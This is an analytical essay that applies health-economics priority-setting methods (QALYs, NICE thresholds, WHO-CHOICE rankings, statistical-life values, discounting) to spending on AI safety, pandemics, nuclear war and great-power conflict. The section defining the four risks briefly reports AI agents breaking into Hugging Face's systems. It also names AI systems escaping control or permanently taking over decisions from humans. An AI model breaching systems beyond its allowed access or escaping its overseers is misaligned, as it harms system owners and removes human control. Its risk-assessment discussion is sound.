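# Comparing spending on AI safety, pandemics, nuclear war and geopolitical conflict with the priority-setting methods of health systems

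## How health systems compare interventions, and the four risks to be compared

Cost-effectiveness analysis is the main method public health systems use to choose which treatments to pay for. Analysts use trials and other outcome data to estimate the benefits of different treatments in a single unit, then divide the extra cost of each treatment by its extra benefit. The health system funds the treatments that cost less per unit of benefit than an agreed limit. England has had a national body for this work since 1999, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a similar programme for about as long.

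Governments and foundations that want to prevent rare disasters face a similar choice. A million pounds spent on artificial intelligence (AI) safety research cannot also pay for disease surveillance, inspections of nuclear arsenals or talks between rival powers. Whether the health method could guide that choice depends on what each of its steps requires. Those steps are easiest to see in health care, where they have been used for decades.

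### Why a fixed budget forces comparison

England's national body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new medicines and devices but does not set the NHS budget. NICE (2022) explains in its appraisal manual, last updated in March 2026, that it uses cost-effectiveness analysis to get as much health as possible from a fixed budget.

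Suppose a new cancer drug would cost the NHS £10 million a year. If the budget does not grow, the money has to come from elsewhere in the service, perhaps from hip operations or mental health nurses. Economists call the benefit given up the opportunity cost. The people who lose that benefit usually never find out, since nobody tells a patient that a drug for another disease has lengthened the queue for a hip operation. Because the money may come from any part of the service, the payer needs to compare the new drug with what the £10 million would have achieved in any part of the service, not only with other cancer drugs.

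Comparing interventions requires a common unit. Doctors measure the benefit of a cancer drug by months of survival, a hip operation by pain and walking distance, and an antidepressant by a score on a mood questionnaire, and none of these measures converts into the others.

### QALYs, DALYs and the cost-effectiveness ratio

NICE's unit is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. To find the QALYs that a treatment yields, analysts multiply the time a patient spends in each state of health by the value of that state, then add up the results. The values are on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. Four years at a value of 0.5 make 2 QALYs, the same as two years in full health.

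The values come from two groups. Patients describe their own health, normally on a short standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. A representative sample of the British public supplies the weights by choosing between hypothetical states of health. The weights can change. In August 2026 NICE moved from a version of the questionnaire with three possible answers per item to one with five, and Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve life without prolonging it. Lamb was writing for the British drug industry's trade association, which has an interest in the matter, but a change in the questionnaire can still alter the measured value of a drug that has not changed.

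Studies of poorer countries more often use the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. *Intervention Cost-Effectiveness* (Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles, 2006) describes it as a single measure that combines years lived with disability and years lost to early death. Someone who dies 30 years early loses 30 DALYs, and someone who lives for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health loses 2. A good programme adds QALYs or averts DALYs. Averting one DALY is only roughly equivalent to gaining one QALY, because the two measures use weights from different surveys.

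After choosing a unit of benefit, the analyst can calculate an option's incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is its extra cost divided by its extra benefit compared with the next best option.

ratio = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care)

In an invented example, patients with a chronic illness live four years at a quality-of-life value of 0.5 under current care, which gives them 2.0 QALYs and costs £7,000. With a new drug, they live the same four years at 0.65, which gives them 2.6 QALYs and costs £25,000 in total. The drug adds 0.6 QALY for an extra £18,000, or £30,000 per QALY. A different drug with the same total cost would have the same ratio if it gave patients one more year of life at a value of 0.6 but didn't improve the quality of the four years they already had.

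Payers judge a ratio against a cost-effectiveness threshold, the highest cost per unit of benefit that they will accept. In principle, the threshold represents the opportunity cost. If the services that lose money would have produced one QALY for every £25,000, then a drug that costs more than £25,000 per QALY reduces health overall. The invented drug takes £18,000 from those services, which would have produced 0.72 QALYs with it. The drug produces 0.6, a net loss of 0.12. If the displaced services had needed £35,000 to produce a QALY, the loss would have been only about 0.51 QALYs, and the drug would have produced a net gain of about 0.09. NICE calls this difference the net health benefit and asks for it at both thresholds.

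### NICE's procedure and its threshold in 2026

NICE begins an appraisal by setting a scope, which specifies the patients to be considered and the existing treatments the new one will be compared with. The manufacturer then submits its evidence and an economic model, an outside assessment group examines both, and an independent committee weighs them after hearing from clinicians and patients. The committee's draft can go out for comment, and the parties can appeal against the final version. If the treatment is recommended, the NHS is legally required to pay for it, normally within three months.

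NICE prescribes a standard set of methods, called the reference case, so that a decision about arthritis is comparable with one about leukaemia. Estimates of a treatment's effect are based on a systematic review of the studies. The only costs counted are those to the NHS and social care, so wages that patients lose through illness are left out. The model has to cover a long enough period to capture every important difference between the treatments, often a lifetime. Future costs and health effects are discounted by 3.5% a year, so a QALY gained 30 years from now counts as about 0.36 of a QALY today. An extra QALY has the same weight whoever receives it, with a few stated exceptions.

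For about twenty years the threshold was a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. It is now £25,000 to £35,000. The government announced the rise on 1 December 2025, and NICE has applied it to technology appraisals since April 2026, including those already under way. The reason came from outside health economics. Baroness Merron, a health minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the increase formed part of the pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, as Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) records. According to OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics, the deal promised British drug exports a tariff of 0% for at least three years, in return for more NHS spending on medicines, from 0.3% of national income to 0.6%. The commentary also raises the question whether any evidence lay behind the new numbers. (How a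 payer ought to set a threshold is a matter for the discussion of budgets.)

The immediate effect looks modest. NICE (2025) already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the higher range to add three to five more. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* reports the manufacturers' estimate. That figure includes the patients who would get the new drugs, but does not subtract the patients elsewhere in the NHS whose services would lose funding to pay for them. A threshold is meant to account for both groups.

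NICE says it cannot set a precise limit because it does not know the cost and health benefit of every service that a new drug might displace. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally approves the drug. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it considers how certain the estimate is, whether the QALY has missed some benefit, and whether the treatment narrows health inequalities. Above £35,000, the higher the figure, the stronger the case for approval must be. The invented drug, at £30,000, would have been at the top of the old range and is in the middle of the new one.

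Committees can also give extra weight to QALYs for severe illness. They measure severity by how much future health patients lose under current care, both in QALYs and as a share of what other people of the same age and sex can expect. If the patients in the example would have had 15 QALYs ahead of them without the illness, and have 2 under current care, they lose 13, or 87%. Either figure is enough for a weight of 1.2, so the drug's 0.6 QALY counts as 0.72 and its cost per QALY falls to £25,000. In the most severe cases the weight is 1.7. NICE runs a separate programme for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, with a limit of £100,000 per QALY that can in effect reach £300,000 when the gain per patient is very large. NICE explains the higher limits by the difficulty of developing medicines, and of gathering evidence, for very small groups of patients.

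It is hard to judge how committees have used the new range so far. *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*, by Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, compares 12 appraisals that ended in approval under the new range with 13 from the spring of 2025. Four of the 12 had ratios at the upper end of the range or above it, against two of the 13. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, who work for a consultancy, conclude that committees are using the range in full. That may be right, but a difference of two appraisals is weak evidence of a trend, and the sample excludes drugs that committees turned down.

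Lenacapavir is an injection that people at risk of HIV take twice a year to avoid infection. In draft guidance of September 2026, NICE accepted that it prevents HIV better than daily pills do but found that it was not a cost-effective use of NHS money, according to *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (Bone, 2026). *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP* (Collins, 2026), written for a patient organisation, puts the drug's efficacy close to 100% and attributes the refusal to its price, which gave a ratio above roughly £30,000 per QALY. Generic manufacturers have promised the same drug to low-income countries for $40 a year. The ratio therefore depends on the drug's price and on how well the next best option already works, as well as on the drug itself.

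In an older case, from 2016, NICE refused Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis drug, because its likely benefits did not justify its cost, according to *NICE's new methods*. The same article gives the example of amantadine, an influenza drug that was refused because there was no reliable evidence that it worked.

### Ranking interventions for poorer countries

NICE takes one new treatment at a time and compares it with what the NHS already does. The WHO's programme, Choosing Interventions that are Cost-Effective (WHO-CHOICE), instead ranks many interventions together, each against an imaginary baseline in which the health system does nothing. *Progressive Realisation of Universal Health Coverage in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Bertram, Lauer and colleagues, 2021) does this for 479 interventions in 20 disease and risk-factor groups. The ranking starts with the intervention that has the lowest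 cost per healthy year of life. Each further step compares the extra cost and extra health from adding another intervention, and drops any option that costs more and achieves less than its rival, until every intervention has been included or excluded. For South-East Asia, the resulting list has 60 interventions. It starts with policies to cut salt in food, at $0.23 per healthy year, and ends with a law on bicycle helmets, at an extra $23,692 per healthy year. The whole package would cost $19.80 per person per year in the long run, in 2010 prices. The paper sets no budget limit, so a country using the list would work down it until its money ran out.

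The cost of gaining a healthy year of life varies greatly between interventions. In eastern sub-Saharan Africa, it is about $3 for a higher tobacco tax, $11 for measles vaccine, $95 for adding a malaria vaccine to other malaria measures, and $5,747 for standard blood sugar control in diabetes. If these estimates are even roughly right, a health ministry that moved money from the bottom of this list to the top could gain hundreds of times as much health for the same sum. Most of the practical case for the method rests on differences this large. Small errors in the estimates matter little when options differ a thousandfold, but they matter a good deal for the many interventions in the middle of the range, whose costs per healthy year are similar.

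The Disease Control Priorities project, which the World Bank publishes, does similar work by reviewing the published evidence and sorting it into packages. *Universal health coverage and intersectoral action for health* summarises the third edition, which set out 21 essential packages of health services and 71 policies outside the health sector. In the fourth edition, countries instead lead their own priority setting. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues edited one of its volumes, *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* (2026), so health economists have already begun to apply their tools to one of the four risks considered here.

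### The parts of the method

Taken apart, the method has seven components. A comparison of catastrophic risks would need some version of each.

1. Analysts need a unit of benefit. NICE counts QALYs and WHO-CHOICE counts healthy years of life.
2. They need the size of the problem: how many people fall ill, and how much health they lose under current care. WHO-CHOICE takes this from population and disease data for each region.
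3. They need the effect of the intervention on that problem. NICE prefers randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and pools them in a systematic review.
4. The payer needs a threshold, or a budget that cuts off a ranked list. Either one brings in the opportunity cost.
5. Uncertainty analysis gives the chance that the answer is wrong. Analysts run the model many times with different plausible inputs and report how often each treatment comes out best. Where the doubt is too great but more data could settle it, NICE can fund a medicine for a trial period of up to five years while the evidence comes in.
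6. The calculation assumes that programmes are independent, so that the benefit of one does not depend on whether the payer also funds another. Bertram and colleagues built most of their disease models separately and say that this may overstate some benefits.
7. A fair procedure turns the numbers into a decision that people can accept. NICE has its scopes, independent committees, consultation and appeals for this purpose, and committees may depart from the ratio if they give reasons.

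### The four risks and what the world spends on them

Health systems apply these steps to diseases that occur every year and for which records exist. The four risks below differ in kind from one another and from most diseases, and people use their names loosely, so each needs a definition.

The risk from advanced AI is the chance that very capable AI systems escape the control of the people who run them, or that people use them to cause mass harm. A typical intervention is research on how to test and supervise AI models. Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that does such research, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

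A pandemic is an infectious disease that spreads across the world. The definition here includes outbreaks that start in animals, through a laboratory accident, or by deliberate release. A typical intervention is a surveillance network that detects an unusual infection early and shares its genetic sequence, so other countries can act before cases multiply.

Nuclear war is the use of nuclear weapons by one state against another, whether by decision, by mistake or through the escalation of a conventional war. The classic intervention is a treaty that limits the number of warheads and lets each side inspect the other's.

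Great-power conflict is war between the states with the strongest armed forces, above all the United States, China and Russia. It could kill millions of people even without nuclear weapons, and it is one of the more likely ways for a nuclear war to start, so the two categories overlap. A typical intervention is a standing channel between military commands, or regular unofficial meetings of former officials and scholars, where rivals can clear up a misunderstanding before it becomes a crisis.

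Pandemics have the clearest spending figures. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, Fan, Kim and colleagues' chapter in the World Bank volume, puts investment in preparedness on the order of $10 billion a year, or a little more than a dollar per person. The chapter separates prevention (stopping a pathogen from reaching people or spreading easily among them) from preparedness (building the capacity to respond to an outbreak). It is hard to say exactly what the $10 billion covers, because the two phases overlap in practice and laboratories that watch for new pathogens also serve ordinary patients.

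Spending once a pandemic has begun is far larger. Fan and colleagues estimate that $91.6 billion went on health support for COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023, nearly all of it for the response. Their figures mainly cover international development finance, so they leave out most of what rich countries spent on their own people. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) estimates that the pandemic caused some 28 million excess deaths and trillions of dollars in lost output. Campaigners often cite the striking contrast between those losses and $10 billion a year, but it does not show what an additional $1 billion would achieve.

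Figures for AI safety are much patchier. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, an American foundation. This one grant gives a sense of scale but is only a lower bound on total spending. A total would have to include other foundation grants, the budgets of public testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and the safety teams inside AI companies, whose costs are hard to separate from ordinary product development. The same article reports that Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. That projection covers giving to every cause, not just AI safety, and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

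Estimates of spending to prevent nuclear war and great-power conflict depend on whether deterrence counts as prevention. If it does, the relevant figures include the world's military spending, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about $2.7 trillion in 2024, and the nine nuclear-armed states' spending on their arsenals, which the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put at about $100 billion that year. A narrower definition would include only inspectors, crisis hotlines, arms-control diplomacy and research grants. Spending on these is a small fraction of either figure, and it is scattered across foreign ministries, defence departments, international agencies and a few foundations, so any total is an estimate that depends on what the estimator counts. The definition matters more here than for the other two risks, because people disagree about whether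 spending on deterrence lowers the risk at all. Defenders of deterrence credit it with keeping the large powers from fighting one another since 1945, while critics think that arsenals and arms races make a catastrophe more likely.

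## A common unit of benefit: life-years, statistical lives and points of extinction risk

NICE can compare a hip operation with an antidepressant because both kinds of patient can fill in a questionnaire about their health. The benefit of a programme against nuclear war is harder to observe because it is a slightly smaller chance of a war that may never happen. Analysts have expressed such benefits in four units: expected deaths averted, life-years, money, and points of existential risk (the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). Every conversion between units needs assumptions, some of which change the answer by a factor of thousands.

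### Deaths, life-years and basis points

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of such an event by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). It averts 0.0001 × 5 billion = 500,000 expected deaths, at $2,000 each. The 500,000 is an average, because the programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 5 billion people and otherwise makes no difference.

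Life-years saved are the deaths averted multiplied by the years each person would otherwise have lived. At 50 years per person, the programme saves 25 million life-years at $40 each. Fifty years is probably too high. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a rough estimate that counts only people now alive, subtracts the world's mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 years, which would raise the cost to about $62 per life-year. The 32.5 figure is a little too low, because people who have reached 38 live beyond 70.5 on average.

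The choice between deaths and life-years affects how pandemics compare with war. COVID-19 killed mostly older people, who lost perhaps ten years each, while a nuclear attack on a city kills people of every age. Counting deaths instead of life-years therefore makes protection against another COVID-19 look more valuable relative to arms control.

Basis points of existential risk averted per billion dollars are a convenient unit for comparing programmes that all aim to prevent extinction, because they require no figures for deaths or ages. Comparing any of these programmes with a hospital also requires a judgement about how much would be lost if humanity died out.

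### The value of a statistical life

Governments that weigh lives against money use the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one expected death. If a new road barrier would cut the risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 drivers, it would prevent one death among them on average. If each driver would pay $1,420 for the barrier, the value of a statistical life would be their combined $14.2 million. That is the current American figure, from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

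Economists estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death by surveying them or by studying their choices, such as the prices they pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and the extra wages they receive for dangerous work like servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones more on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley. Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are or may have no safer job to choose, and people answering a survey find it hard to say what a risk of 1 in 10,000 means to them.

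Shulman and Thornley apply the figure to catastrophes by assuming that everyone in the world is equally likely to die in one. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, an American's chance of dying in an event that kills 5 billion is at least 5/9. Reducing the risk of such an event by one basis point would then save about 18,300 American lives in expectation (0.0001 × 5/9 × 330 million), worth about $260 billion at $14.2 million each. Shulman and Thornley use a similar calculation, with older and more cautious figures, to argue that the United States should spend far more on prevention.

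The same multiplication for the whole world would give 500,000 × $14.2 million, or $7.1 trillion, but only if every life is valued at the American figure. The US Department of Transportation's 2013 *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* assumes that the value rises in proportion to income. If analysts applied that rule between countries as well as between years, the value of a statistical life in a country with a tenth of American income would be $1.42 million, and a disease surveillance network that mostly protected people in such countries would score about a tenth as much per life as one that protected Americans. QALYs avoid this problem because a year of full health counts the same for rich and poor. A funder who compares global programmes in money has to choose between a single world price and a scale on which richer people's lives count for more.

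American agencies also disagree about age and the manner of death. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value of a statistical life for people under 18, to as much as $26 million, and on 24 February 2026 it withdrew the change, as PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* describes. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for doubling. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. They think deaths from nuclear winter and engineered disease should also be given a higher value.

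A more basic difficulty is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from small changes in risk. The surveys and wage studies cover cuts of close to one basis point, not ten percentage points. Multiplying up would imply that each American should pay $1.42 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, which is more than most people have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids the problem by estimating the share of all consumption that a planner acting for society would give up, which cannot exceed 100%. To avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment AI systems take control, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year. That number depends on how the model weighs survival against consumption, and no market or survey has tested it at anything like this scale.

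Someone who buys a smoke alarm pays for their own survival in a world that will otherwise carry on as before, so the price does not include what they would give to keep everyone else alive. Boslough (2019), writing about asteroid impacts, argues that people place very different values on losses such as ecosystems, cultural sites and individual lives, and that nobody can quantify them objectively. He discusses a ballpark estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that it would be worth spending $1 billion a year on asteroid risk. Rees's estimate values a billion deaths at several million dollars each and adds a decade of lost world output for the recovery.

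Governments can also stop using the unit. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA will no longer calculate the economic benefits to health when it sets limits on air pollution, and will consider only the cost to industry. Under a rule like that, an assessment would count no benefits from a programme that only prevents deaths.

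### A cost per life-year for preventing extinction

The best-known attempt to put extinction risk into the units of health economics concerns biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculate

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the programme, N is the number of events expected in a century, L is the life-years lost in each event, and R is the fraction of the risk that the programme removes.

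For C they use $250 billion, roughly what it would cost to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank had estimated that reaching those standards would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics, so they set R at 20% for ordinary biological attacks. For extinction they lower it to 1%, since anyone who designed a disease to kill everybody would design it to defeat medicine. For L they assume that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, which they round to 10¹⁶.

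N is the weakest number. They estimate it in three ways, from a survey of people at a 2008 conference, from a study of accidents in pathogen research, and by extrapolating from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. In the survey's worst case, N is 0.02, so the programme saves 0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01 = 2 × 10¹² life-years, at $0.125 each. In the best case for laboratory accidents, N is 1.6 in a million and a life-year costs about $1,600. They present these as rough guesses, good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

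Nearly all of those life-years belong to people who have not been born. The last column of the table below is a recalculation that is not in their paper. It keeps their formula and values of C, N and R, but replaces 10¹⁶ with the 3.75 × 10¹¹ life-years of people now alive (7.5 billion people with 50 years each).

| Source of the estimate of N | Events per century (N) | Cost per life-year, future people included | Cost per life-year, people now alive only (own arithmetic) |
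|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: conference survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $3,300 to $133,000 |
| Extinction: accidents in pathogen research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $830,000 to $42 million |
| Extinction: past attacks and wars | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $480,000 to $1.3 million |
| Ordinary biological disaster, 10,000 to 100,000 deaths | 1 | $250,000 to $2.5 million | $250,000 to $2.5 million |

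If future people are counted, preventing extinction does better than preventing ordinary disasters by a factor of at least 100, whichever estimate of the risk is used. If they are not, preventing extinction is still better on the survey estimate, the two are about equal on the extrapolation from past attacks, and preventing ordinary disasters is mostly better on the laboratory figures. Assuming 32.5 years per person instead of 50 would make all the extinction figures in the last column about 50% higher.

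The table overstates the cost per life-year because each row counts the full $250 billion, although the same clinics and laboratories would reduce every kind of risk at once. It also has nothing between 100,000 deaths and extinction, which leaves out pandemics like COVID-19, with the Independent Panel's 28 million excess deaths. Shulman and Thornley estimate that pandemics that bad occur about once a century. If the $250 billion prevented a fifth of them, it would avert 5.6 million expected deaths at about $45,000 each, or $4,500 per life-year if each victim lost ten years. That is cheaper than almost everything in the last column, and it doesn't depend on a guess about extinction.

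### Whether to count people who do not yet exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second was many times worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Others think there is nothing wrong with a person never coming into existence, since nobody is there to suffer the loss. On that view, extinction is terrible because about 8 billion people die, and a catastrophe that kills 99% of them is almost as bad.

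In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) sided with Parfit and applied his view in a cost-effectiveness analysis of asteroid defence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who borrowed his figure of 1.6 million years, report his result as about $2.50 per life-year. One basis point of extinction risk contains 1.6 × 10¹² of Matheny's life-years, so the cost is $4 trillion per basis point. This is a rate, since the chance of an extinction-level impact in any century is much smaller than a basis point and nobody could buy a whole one. For people now alive, a basis point is 750,000 expected deaths, so each death averted costs about $5.3 million and each life-year about $107,000. NICE would refuse a drug at that cost per life-year, but the US Department of Transportation would approve a road barrier at that cost per death averted. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* also works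 in basis points. It starts from an asteroid programme costing $250 million a year and borrows Matheny's assumption that defence would stop half of the dangerous impacts.

RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes Matheny as saying that ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. According to the article, valuing each present and future life at a modest $50,000 would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on preventing an asteroid strike, more than nine times the size of the world economy.

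Shulman and Thornley object to counting benefits to unborn people and then testing the result against a threshold such as $100,000 per QALY, as they say Matheny does. Such thresholds reflect what people alive today will pay or give up for their own health. Almost any programme would pass this test, and governments that followed it would spend more on guarding against catastrophes than most of their citizens would accept. Shulman and Thornley recommend that people who care about the far future make that argument to the public, and that governments then pay for things such as refuges if citizens turn out to want them.

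Their objection is about democratic politics and leaves open whether future people matter. There is also an accounting problem behind it. Money spent on asteroid defence could have funded a vaccine programme or a school, which also affect people who are not yet born. An analyst who counts future generations in the benefit must also count them in the opportunity cost, and thresholds for health care leave them out.

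Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants that future people matter and disputes how many of them a programme would save. A programme that prevents an extinction this century does not guarantee 1.6 million years of survival, because something else may kill everyone in the next century or the one after. *High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, sets out the simplest version. Let every century of human life have the same value v and the same probability r of ending in extinction. For people who survive this century, the expected value of what they gain is

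v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying this by v/r gives f × v, which does not depend on r. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk (f = 1) would therefore be worth only v, the value of one century of human life.

A century with 10 billion people contains 10¹² life-years. If r is 20%, which is near the estimates of many people who worry about extinction, v/r is five centuries and a basis point of extinction risk is worth 5 × 10⁸ life-years. A basis point is worth 10¹² life-years on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions, and 3.75 × 10⁷ if only people now alive are counted. Including future people therefore multiplies the benefit by about 27,000 on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions and by about 13 on Thorstad's.

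Thorstad also reworks their table, assuming a total risk of 20% per century and a programme that lowers biological risk only in this century. The cost per life-year is then $35,000 to $100,000 using the extrapolation from past attacks, $60,000 to $3.1 million using the laboratory figures, and $250 to $10,000 using the survey. Thorstad gives the survey's upper figure as $1,000 because he copied the low end of the survey range as 0.005 instead of 0.0005. For comparison, he puts the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year. If the total risk were 1% per century, all the programme's costs per life-year would fall by a factor of about twenty, so the programme is less cost-effective when the assumed total risk is higher.

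The main reply is that r may not stay high. If humanity is passing through a dangerous period that will end, surviving it is worth a great deal. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. This falls to 2.8 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He doubts that the danger will end soon, because the technical progress that created it will continue, and he rejects the argument that richer societies will spend enough to make themselves safe. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

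His opponents do not need to be confident that it will end. If there is even a 1% chance that humanity lasts for a million years, the average over both possibilities is about 10¹⁰ life-years per basis point, twenty times Thorstad's figure. The expected value then comes almost entirely from a future that the analyst thinks unlikely. Thorstad also cites demographers, however, who project that if birth rates settle below replacement, at most about 30 billion more people will be born. At 80 years each, they would live 2.4 × 10¹² years in total, several thousand times fewer than the 10¹⁶ in the million-year case.

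This dispute matters little when comparing a programme that prevents extinction by AI with one that prevents extinction by an engineered virus, because the number of future people multiplies both benefits equally and cancels out. It matters a great deal when comparing either programme with preventing a war from which the survivors would recover, or with spending on a hospital.

### Discounting

NICE discounts later benefits by 3.5% a year, one of several rates in official use. According to Shulman and Thornley, the EPA has used 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to try 3% and 7%. One reason for discounting is that money invested today will buy more later. Another is that people prefer good things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. Few philosophers object to discounting money for the first reason, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie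 note that most who have studied the question reject the idea that a person's life is worth less because it comes later.

At NICE's discount rate of 3.5% a year, a life-year a hundred years from now counts as about 0.03 of one today. A constant population of ten billion living on Earth for ever would have a total weight of about 286 billion life-years, less than the 375 billion undiscounted life-years of the people now alive. An agency that adopts this rate has therefore largely decided how much future generations count, even if it never considered the question directly. Thorstad's background risk of 20% per century also works like a discount rate, but a much lower one of about 0.22% a year.

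Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat their calculation with discounting, for officials who answer mainly to people alive today. At 5% a year, the survey estimate of risk gives a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 they consider reasonable for health care in rich countries. The other two estimates of risk are lower and give $190,000 to $16 million, and they accept that ordinary health care is the better purchase on those estimates. Discounting at 1% lowers the cost per life-year by only about two fifths, because the discount applies to both the programme's costs and its benefits.

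Discounting also affects the comparison between the four risks, because they may not peak at the same time. At 3.5%, a death averted five years from now counts more than three times as much as one averted forty years from now. If a funder expects dangerous AI systems within a few years and thinks the danger of nuclear war will persist for generations, discounting alone will shift money towards AI safety.

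### Outcomes other than death

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Advanced AI systems might permanently take over decisions from humans without killing anyone. A government might use new technology to make itself impossible to remove. A great-power war might leave most people alive but destroy the courts, schools and public services they depend on. Life-years measure these disasters poorly or not at all.

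QALYs can in principle measure harms other than death, but their weights come from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers only a person's health. A healthy person living under a permanent dictatorship could score close to 1. The questionnaire would capture the illness and distress that follow when institutions collapse, but not the loss of elections or fair trials.

An analyst could try to extend the scale by asking people how many years of life they would give up to avoid living without political freedom. No agreed weights exist for this, and small differences between them would have large effects. Suppose 10 billion people live under a lasting tyranny. If a year there counts as 0.9 of a year in freedom, they lose a billion life-years annually, and the loss equals the death of everyone now alive after 375 years. If a year counts as 0.5, this takes 75 years. People who have lived under different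 governments would probably give different answers, and hardly anyone can picture daily life under AI control well enough to answer.

Most published models do not address this question. Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, partly to keep the mathematics simple and partly because on many views little of value would remain afterwards. This gives life after a permanent loss of control a weight near zero. Surveys can also combine the two outcomes. One survey of machine learning researchers, which Shulman and Thornley cite, asked for the probability that AI would cause either extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but we cannot tell from it how many deaths the respondents had in mind.

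The choice of unit can decide how AI safety compares with arms control before anyone has estimated a cost. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion people and the survivors rebuilt, it would count as 5 billion deaths but not as an existential catastrophe. A permanent loss of control to AI systems would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed alive and well. A funder who wants to count both deaths and existential catastrophes has to choose an exchange rate between them.

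## How likely each catastrophe is

Health analysts can usually look up how many people a disease kills. Statistical offices count lung cancer deaths every year, for example, and next year's total will be close to this year's. There has never been a nuclear war between two states, so analysts have to estimate its probability, and reasonable people's estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

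*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong and have statistical models of how often it does. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, the paper argues, analysts cannot yet list the harms, so they cannot assign probabilities to the ones they have not thought of.

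The four risks differ in how much historical evidence there is for estimating their likelihood. Historians have records of many pandemics and a few great-power wars, but only near misses for nuclear war and no event on the same scale for an AI catastrophe.

### Pandemics: a curve fitted to past outbreaks

Insurers who cover floods use an exceedance curve, which gives the annual chance of a loss at least as large as any given size. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, drew one for influenza. They measure severity, s, as extra deaths per 10,000 people in a year, and write r(s) for the annual probability of a pandemic at least that severe. If r(s) is 1%, such a pandemic comes about once in 100 years. The expected death rate is the area under the curve:

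expected severity = ∫ r(s) ds, over all s from 0 upwards

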